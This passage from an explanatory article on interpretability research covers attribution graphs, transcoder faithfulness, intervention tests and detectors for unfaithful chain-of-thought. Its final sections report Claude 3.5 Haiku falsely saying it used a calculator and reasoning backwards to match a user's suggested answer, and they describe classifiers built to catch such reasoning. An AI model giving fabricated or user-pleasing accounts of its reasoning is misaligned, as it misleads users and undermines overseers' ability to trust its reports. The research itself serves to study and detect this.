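where W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. A dictionary can write each stream as a sum of feature vectors v_i multiplied by their activations a_i, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with biases and errors

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, i at the query and j at the key. A positive term raises the score for that position and a negative term lowers it. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same on every prompt, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows with the same formula.

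The number of terms grows quickly. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and examine the largest.

The researchers also have to find out which heads matter for a given edge. Information can pass between features in distant layers through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced only from each layer to the next, so that no edge could pass through more than one head in sequence. The drawback is that, unlike with transcoders, the steps through MLPs are not linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

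For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method recovered both steps. Heads at "Sally" attended to "Aunt" because features for first names matched features for titles that come before a name. At the second "Aunt", the important heads attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, the researchers turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only when calculating where certain heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, so some heads seem to compensate when others stop attending.

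In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers also moved the "correct answer" features from option B to A or C, and the results supported the proposed mechanism.

### Heads for "Yes" and heads for "No"

The method also uncovered a conflict that a graph with frozen attention would have missed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties and "No" to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features got much of their input from the word "banana", through similar features, so the inputs didn't explain why the model answered one way or the other.

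One set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the information when the statement was true, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it when the statement was false. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, and "banana" and "red" did the opposite. So the same evidence supports one answer and suppresses the route to the other.

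In the yellow prompt, the researchers then turned down a "yellow" feature and turned up a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' attention. The discordance heads attended more to "banana", the concordance heads attended less, and the answer changed to "No". Because the experiment affected both sets of heads at once, it can't show how much each contributed. In other experiments that separated them, scaling the output of even one concordance or discordance head changed the answer, but changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. A "Yes" may require several checks to succeed, while one clear mismatch may be enough for a "No".

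The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the statement.

These explanations still cover only the attention scores. After the softmax, the weights at all positions sum to 1, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low. The method gives the negative terms at every position, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of word order for future work. They named each head by its role on one prompt but didn't expect that to be its only role. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) have since released a tool for examining what a head does across many texts.

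### Newer ways to simplify attention

One behaviour can be spread across several attention heads, which makes it hard to find by studying each head separately. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attention layer with many smaller units, only a few of which are active at a time. A team at Fudan University combined these units with transcoders to give both the attention and MLP parts of every layer a sparse replacement. The resulting graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, list the feature pairs that contributed most to where each attention unit attended.

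Kamath and colleagues tried two ways of adding attention features to a transcoder graph, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they used autoencoders on the residual stream instead.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its attention heads attend to fewer positions. The study compared ten pruned attribution graphs from such a model with graphs from the ordinary GPT-2. In the sparse model, accounting for 90% of the effect behind an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. But the extra training changes the model, so these simpler graphs don't necessarily describe how the original model works.

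### Where a trace stops

Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have no incoming edges, so any path traced backwards to one ends there. If the dictionary lacks a feature for some suppressor, a negative edge from an error node may be the only sign of it, and a researcher can't tell what produced it.

Error nodes can hide nearly everything a researcher wants to trace. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that steals passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. The transcoder's errors were probably so large because such text is unlike most of its training data.

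Tracing works better on ordinary prompts, though errors still add up. For the "telephone" prompt, the 18-layer model's cross-layer graph accounted for 80% of an average node's input (its completeness score) but traced only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt (its replacement score). Both scores are for this single graph.

The replacement score is lower because each step backwards loses something. If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources, a path of 2.3 steps, the average length for cross-layer transcoders, keeps about

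0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

of the influence. With the per-layer graph's completeness of 0.78 and an average of 3.7 steps, the same calculation gives about 0.40, close to that graph's actual replacement score of 0.37. This is only a rough calculation, since the average lengths don't come from this prompt, but it shows why two graphs with similar completeness can differ so much in how far back they reach.

Neither score shows whether the missing part was important. In the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues explained how the "correct answer" features attracted attention, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. These features seemed to combine information from "1945" with information from the question, and error nodes obscured the part that came from the question.

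Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, with diminishing returns. They also tend to contain narrower features, so "during" would be split among even more of them. Tracing neurons instead of features avoids the errors.

### Six components that predict "her"

A circuit can also be incomplete when it reproduces the right answer with more confidence than the model itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, demonstrated this by decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

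W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each term is a "subcomponent", which responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes one direction to its output, u_c. The researchers train the subcomponents so that only a few are needed on any given input. Switching off the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. To enforce this, training repeatedly searches for the combination that changes the output most. The researchers applied the method to the attention layers and MLPs of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and found about 10,000 subcomponents in use.

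Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The researchers ran two searches for a small set of subcomponents behind this prediction. In the easier search, the set only had to predict "her" with all other subcomponents switched off. In the stricter search, it also had to predict "her" when other subcomponents were partly or fully on, including in the most damaging combination the search could find.

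| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest off | Probability with the most damaging combination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two sensible pathways. One carries the female gender of "princess" to the word "lost", and the other responds to the verb and promotes pronouns that could follow it. These pathways almost exactly match the strongest positive pathways in the 150-subcomponent graph, so a researcher who followed only the largest positive edges back from "her" would have found much the same circuit.

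Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words. An example with invented numbers shows why the easier search can't detect the missing suppression. Suppose one pathway adds 3 to the logit of "her", a second adds 4 to the logit of "his", and a third part of the model subtracts 3 from the logit of "his". If these are the only possible words, the probability of "her" is 0.88. Keeping only the first pathway raises it to 0.95, because this also removes the support for "his". Restoring the second pathway without the suppressor lowers it to 0.27.

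Switching off everything outside a circuit removes the competing computations, so nothing needs to be suppressed. A search for the smallest circuit that still gives the right answer will therefore tend to discard the suppressors. This makes a circuit suspect if it is more confident than the whole model, as this one is. Success on a new prompt is not much reassurance either, since the same six subcomponents also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the existing research on circuits.

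In this example, the main competing prediction is probably "his". When the researchers removed one of the six subcomponents from the full model, "his" became the most likely word. They also found six subcomponents that predict "his" after "The prince lost", and these still predicted "his" when the prompt was about a princess. This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless evidence of a female subject overrides it. The researchers haven't worked out which of the 150 subcomponents suppress "his", or what most of the others do.

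The stricter search may be too strict, because it can combine many tiny effects from parts of the network that hardly matter in a normal run. Some of the 150 subcomponents may be needed only because of such combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how strict the test should be. Their decomposition holds up under a short search for damaging combinations but fails badly under a longer one.

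Another of their experiments doesn't rely only on the search for damaging combinations. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. The stricter search produced a circuit of 158 subcomponents, including several that write the output of the attention heads in the second of the four layers (layer 1, counting from zero). With everything outside the circuit switched off, removing these subcomponents left the probability of ">" at about 1. Removing them from the full model lowered it from 0.547 to 0.015. The end of the document then became the most likely prediction, so the removal may have disrupted more than bracket matching. Still, a researcher who tested only the isolated circuit would have concluded that these subcomponents were unnecessary.

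## Testing whether a traced pathway is the one the model uses

The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model's output by construction, so only separate tests can show whether the two work the same way. Even a transcoder with no error would need such tests, because different mechanisms can produce the same output, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. According to the same paper, interventions are a better test because researchers measure their effects in the original model. A transcoder that misrepresents the computation will tend to predict effects that do not appear.

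### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature one at a time, and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the logit did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

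They also switched off earlier features and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured changes was 0.72. This statistic compares rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation, so the graphs were fairly good at identifying which features affect each other most. However, the researchers used absolute values for both, so a pair could still count as a success if the graph showed one feature suppressing another and the intervention showed the opposite. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about suppression than about the strength of influence.

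*DifFRACT* ran a related test on the image generator FLUX.1 and reported comparable agreement, although the 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies.

A more demanding experiment made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their internal states responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. About 36% of the squared length of one response (1 − 0.8²) is therefore perpendicular to the other, which is consistent with the normalised squared error of about 0.4.

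The local replacement model's responses matched the original model's less closely with each further layer. Their directions drifted apart gradually, while their sizes diverged badly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this difference in size arises because the local replacement model holds fixed the factors that rescale the residual stream, whereas the original recalculates them. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better. The researchers froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out how a change would affect where heads attend.

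These results are better evidence for short paths than for long ones. Most of the interventions in the case studies still had the effects the graphs predicted, perhaps because a few strong effects can persist even when much of the surrounding state has diverged. But we shouldn't rely on a graph to predict what any given feature does ten layers later.

### Effects that follow from the method

Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. If a researcher switches off A in the original model, B's activation is almost certain to fall, so the drop is only weak evidence that the model uses this pathway.

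Because B is not a unit in the original model, researchers measure it by taking the dot product of the residual stream with the direction that B responds to. Switching off A removes A's output vector from the stream. The edge from A to B in the graph is calculated from that vector and B's direction, so with attention frozen, B's input has to fall by roughly the size of the edge. If the intervention covers every layer up to the one where B reads the stream, the drop is guaranteed to match the edge.

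The effects on C and on the token are more informative. C will respond as predicted only if the model's own MLPs react to the change in the stream as B's output vectors describe. Lindsey and colleagues note that this can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a real effect, or because the indirect path doesn't exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, since outputs are easy to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder.

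When researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Michael Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a sport. The weakening may largely follow from the method, because the graphs contain direct negative edges between the two groups of features. The model's answer doesn't follow from the method, so it is much stronger evidence that the model uses the traced pathway.

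### Why features need such a hard push

Many of these interventions set features to negative multiples of their usual activation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary only because an intervention captures part of a mechanism. Even if they are right, using negative multiples weakens what we can infer from the result.

Suppose answer X leads answer Y by 3 logits, and one feature supplies 1 of those 3. If the effect stays proportional to the activation, multiplying the activation by M changes the lead to 2 + M:

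| Multiple of normal activation | Lead of X over Y |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 3 |
| 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 |

At a strength of −3, the model switches to Y, although it would still have answered X without the feature. This shows that the feature favours X over Y, but not that the answer depends on it. A researcher who is free to choose the strength can make almost any supporting feature look decisive. Negative activations also put the model in a state that never occurs in a normal run, and leaving the normal range can change the result. In Che and Li's experiments, the "unknown entity" feature clearly raised refusals only when they pushed it beyond its normal range.

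Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, suggest another reason for the large multiples. In five of the seven families of open models they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 in some places. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

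The researchers then scaled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B up or down before it reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it weakened the opposition, and in some layers reversed it, so that the next layer partly restored what was missing. The response also varied by direction: the next layer cancels a change almost completely along some directions and amplifies it by about half along others.

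If the next layer cancels a feature, researchers may have to amplify that feature beyond what the layer can correct. The correction starts to weaken once the previous layer's output has more than doubled. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test this explanation on feature interventions. Constrained patching should prevent some of the correction because it fixes the MLP outputs within its range of layers, but later layers can still respond.

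They also propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might cancel the first two. This would make competition and suppression routine, because the corrections occur on nearly every token. They acknowledge that they didn't test this hypothesis directly.

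### When other parts make up for a missing one

Completely removing a part avoids extreme values, but the rest of the network may then behave differently. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, for example, "backup" heads took over.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they calculated its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the logit fell. Without compensation, the logit should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution,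 and by more if later layers also relied on that layer's output, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

The network compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. In addition, late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less once its support had weakened. An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine:

| Source | Contribution in a normal run | Contribution after removing layer A |
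|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +5.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Late MLP layers | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | +4.0 | +2.5 |

Layer A contributes 5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.5 because the other layers make up 3.5, or 70% of its contribution. McGrath and colleagues found about the same share in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

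Suppression can therefore make a model look as if it has a backup when no part has taken over the missing work. Copy suppression in GPT-2 small has the same effect. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, which seems to explain part of the backup behaviour in that circuit. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might teach models to compensate. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout and still compensated.

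In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

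Some of this repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the logits grow in magnitude. If the scaling factor falls by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia 160M, using the tokens on which the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with output from unrelated text lowered the scaling factor on 91% of these tokens, and setting it to zero did so on all of them. An attribution graph can't predict this effect because it holds the scaling factor fixed.

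An edge in the graph measures what a part contributes in a normal run, while an ablation measures how well the model performs without that part. Their results can therefore differ even when both are correct, and a small effect from removing a part is weak evidence that it normally contributes little.

These studies removed heads and whole layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features also have backups. Ameisen and colleagues ran their feature-to-feature test partly to measure how often inactive components dampen an intervention. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that compensation doesn't usually disrupt the ranking, at least over the few layers they changed.

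### Transcoders that take shortcuts

A traced pathway can also be wrong because of how transcoders learn. Their training rewards accurate outputs and few active features, and a transcoder can achieve both with steps the model doesn't use. Olah (2025) gives a minimal example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary. A small network takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained to imitate it normally learns the right solution, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values at each position.

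Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer. One active feature has a smaller sparsity penalty than three, and the output is still correct. But in the transcoder, each of the three outputs now depends on all three inputs, which isn't true of the original network. Olah largely removed the extra feature by also penalising differences in how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input.

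Cross-layer transcoders allow more shortcuts because a feature in an early layer can write directly to a later layer's output. The short Copenhagen graph may be an example, but nobody knows whether the original model contains the reinforcement that the graph leaves out.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2025) built a network whose steps they knew. It calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second has a single neuron that is active only if both are true.

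A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs to a two-layer network reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, and wrote the second layer's answer directly. In the real network, breaking the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps of the computation.

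Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's output vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. The shortcut of using a single feature therefore incurs half the penalty, before the tanh function further reduces the penalty on large features.

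In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the top answer's support to the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread it fairly evenly across the network. We would expect these results if early features were absorbing later computation, but they don't prove that this happened.

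Per-layer and cross-layer graphs can also lead to different explanations. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and a second group promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Moderately suppressing the second group changed the prediction to "selling". It had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented, so these features aren't specific to one memorised text. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the second group. Most of its connections led back to the first two layers, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

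The intervention supports the per-layer account, but Lange and colleagues admit they can't be certain which graph is right. The model may use a shallow lookup, and the extra structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Their toy network has only 16 possible inputs, whereas a lookup table may be impractical for most of what a language model does. One commenter argued that the wrong steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than its two permitted ones. Lange and colleagues proposed penalising the output vectors for each layer separately. Another commenter had tried this on Qwen 3 and seen little change in how active features were distributed.

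The main arguments for cross-layer transcoders are practical. Their graphs are shorter, which makes them easier to read and less likely to break. If a chain has seven similar features and the transcoder fails to learn any one of them, a researcher may be unable to trace the chain back to the input. Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as cross-layer ones in the direction of their responses to interventions. The sizes of their responses were more accurate one layer after the intervention, but with the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. Neither kind is clearly more faithful overall, so it makes sense to build both graphs when the number of steps matters.

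Combining layers can also hide suppression. Patrawala and colleagues note that one cross-layer feature could represent both what a layer writes and the next layer's correction of it, which they count as an advantage. But an edge adds up everything a feature writes before the target reads the stream. If a feature writes +2.0 in the target's direction at one layer and −1.5 at the next, the graph shows only a single edge of +0.5.

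### Choosing prompts and grouping features

Researchers also choose which examples to publish. Lindsey and colleagues report that they learned something from the graphs for about a quarter of prompts, but this success rate doesn't measure how often the graphs were correct. A graph can suggest a neat explanation that is wrong, and an accurate graph can be too complicated to understand.

The researchers call their examples existence proofs and say that the tools' limits have biased the sample. Their findings can show that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not how common it is. Published graphs will overrepresent parallel pathways if these are easier to trace than computations that depend on attention.

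Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not rearrange the groups to fit the results. However, they chose the intervention strengths by what worked, and Ameisen and colleagues chose the ranges of layers in the same way. Most of their tests changed a whole group of features and checked only the direction of the response, although a graph implies much finer predictions about every feature in it.

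The simplified diagrams leave out more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omitted necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem, and did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining parts could reproduce. That share could be quite low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that in earlier work by Marks and colleagues, the circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

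Labels can be tested separately. *ADAG* gives a language model only a group's label and asks it to predict which input tokens affect the group and which outputs the group promotes or suppresses. For the Dallas circuit, predictions from human labels had an average correlation with the measured effects of 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs. Automatic labels scored 0.77 and 0.81. Human labels were therefore worse than automatic ones at describing a group's effects on outputs, which matter most for identifying suppression. A good score doesn't show that the group forms a single step in the model.

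### Checking graphs against an edited fact

Researchers rarely know in advance what a graph of a real language model should contain, but they can change something specific in the model and check whether the graph changes accordingly. Friedman and Song (2026) did this in *Circuit-Diff* with factual edits to Gemma 2 2B. They used an existing method, MEMIT, to alter the model's weights so that, for example, it gave Rome instead of Paris as the Eiffel Tower's location. They then built graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both.

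Features that appear after the edit should support Rome, and features that disappear should have supported Paris. But listing the differences was almost useless, because across 500 edits about 94% of the features in the edited graphs counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about related facts that the edit should have left alone, and kept only features whose change was larger than nearly all of those. This reduced the share to 14%. In the Eiffel Tower example, the selected features included some for the two cities' names and some for the history and geography associated with them.

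The next test used the features in the unedited model, on 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of the new features, before any filtering, raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit. Activating the same number of features with the highest influence scores in the graph raised it by 5.90. The two sets lowered the old answer's logit about equally (−42.4 and −41.3). After filtering, the features chosen by influence score lowered it more (−35.3 against −24.8). Both comparisons used the strength and range of layers that worked best for each set.

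In the second comparison, influence scores from ordinary attribution graphs identified features that support the existing answer about as well as, or better than, a method that used information about which fact had changed. However, a fall of around 40 logits is far more than is needed to remove an answer, so we can infer little from these numbers about how much the features contribute in a normal run. Single features rarely had much effect.

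The edit also made the transcoder less reliable, especially on the computation that the researchers had changed. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on related facts. Completeness fell by only about 0.06, so the transcoder still appeared to explain most of each step, but much less of the full path than before. Further training on the edited model's activations didn't restore the replacement score.

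## What traces show about how a model reached its output

Even a pathway that passes intervention tests is only a set of features joined by signed edges, so a statement such as "the model considered 492 and rejected it" adds an interpretation. Asking the model how it reached its answer isn't a reliable way to check that interpretation, because a model can describe a computation it didn't perform.

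### Explaining a sum

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then to explain briefly how it got 95. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt, with one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size.

The model's explanation of how it added the numbers is partly right, because the model does look up 6 + 9. But it omits the estimate of the sum, and it mentions carrying a 1, which does not appear in the pathways the researchers describe. They say the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding develops separately, so there is no particular reason for the two to match.

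The model gave this explanation after it had answered. Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer can play a real part in the computation, because the model reads its own text as it produces each new token. Researchers call such writing a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it matches the computation behind the answer. (This is a different property from mechanistic faithfulness.)

### Three derivations

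Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. One required the square root of 0.64. In the graph, the model reaches its answer by computing the square root of 64, so the written step is faithful.

Another problem required cos(23423), which the model can't compute directly. The model wrote that it was using a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. The researchers can't rule out a computation that their method missed. The model might, for instance, favour certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

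In the last case, the model had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have calculated a final answer of 4 by hand. The graph contains features for the suggested 4 and for the later multiplication by 5. These lead to features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" and then to "say 8". The model had worked backwards to a cosine value that would produce the user's answer.

Interventions supported this account. Turning down any group of features in the circuit weakened the groups after it. Turning down "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made an answer beginning with 8 less likely, and turning down "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

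The researchers also varied the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model kept producing derivations that ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

The evidence for backward reasoning is much stronger than the evidence for guessing. Lindsey and colleagues found the backward pathway and intervened on it, whereas they inferred the guess from not finding a calculation.

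Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the backward reasoning. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the written step looks roughly right even though the model didn't calculate it.

The graph doesn't explain why the model used the suggested answer, because it holds attention patterns fixed. The problems were also somewhat artificial, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. They suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, which could make it possible to detect such reasoning automatically.

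### Detecting incorrect steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct and incorrect reasoning steps leave different patterns in attribution graphs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote out solutions to logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems from GSM8K, a standard test. A program labelled each logic and arithmetic step as correct or incorrect. A larger Llama model labelled the steps in the word problems, and the researchers checked many of those labels by hand.

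Researchers built a graph for each step and summarised it with numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer, how much they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was incorrect.

The table shows how often the classifier gives a random incorrect step a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing would get 50%.

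| Test problems | Best of ten other methods | Trained on the same kind of problem | Trained on all three kinds | Best result when trained on one other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 57.0% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but a classifier trained on one kind of problem does poorly on another. When Zhao and colleagues trained one on logic and tested it on word problems, it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. No single pattern seems to mark a reasoning error.

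The classifier would also raise too many false alarms for practical use. To catch 95% of incorrect steps, it would flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two sets. The researchers say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a way to study errors.

Researchers used a trace to correct a model's arithmetic mistake. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. A classifier flagged this step, and the trace showed that a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was very active. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

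The multiplication feature therefore seems to have favoured the wrong operation over the right one. Setting it to zero is also better evidence than forcing it to a negative value. However, Zhao and colleagues say they analysed a model whose MLPs they had already replaced with transcoders, so the original Llama might respond differently.

A model can faithfully write out a mistaken calculation or justify a correct answer with steps it never used, so detecting errors is also different from detecting unfaithful reasoning.

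### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied unfaithfulness directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They used chains of thought that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. Most of the unfaithful ones either justified an answer the model had already settled on or contained steps that sounded coherent but didn't really connect the question to the answer.

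CIE-Scorer saves computation by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. It picks tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what the model predicted next. A neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a vector. CIE-Scorer gets a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's residual stream at one middle layer.

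The method then builds two graphs of the whole chain of thought, one from each set of vectors, with sentences as nodes. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between them:

d = min_π Σ [α(A_ij − B_kl)² + (1 − α)‖x_i − y_k‖²] π_ik π_jl

Here x_i and y_k are the vectors for sentences in the two graphs, and A_ij and B_kl are the strengths of the links between sentences. The weights π match the sentences of one graph to those of the other, and the method uses the matching that gives the smallest distance. The constant α sets how much the links count relative to the vectors.

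Shen and colleagues compared the method with 11 others. The table gives accuracy and F1, a score that falls when a detector misses unfaithful cases or raises false alarms.

| Questions | Best other accuracy | CIE-Scorer accuracy | Best other F1 | CIE-Scorer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.5% | 69.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% |
| Misconceptions | 68.0% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics | 73.7% | 77.0% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
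| Biology | 70.2% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 79.7% |

CIE-Scorer's gains in F1 are fairly small. The strongest competitor was often a language model that only read the reasoning and judged it. Zhao and colleagues' method ran out of memory on the logic and biology questions. On the other two sets, CIE-Scorer took 68% and 47% less time than that method.

Transfer again depended on the subject. A detector trained on biology did slightly better on logic than one trained on logic, with an F1 ratio of 1.04. Most transfers to or from mathematics kept less than half of the F1 score.

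People assigned the labels from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so a high score means that the detector agrees with human judgements, but not that anyone had established how the model reached each answer.

The distance is also not an independent measure of mismatch, because training makes it small for chains of thought labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful. The networks that produce the vectors can therefore learn any difference that separates the two groups. A better test would use cases like the cosine problem, where researchers have confirmed the mechanism by intervention.

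### A hidden goal and a habit

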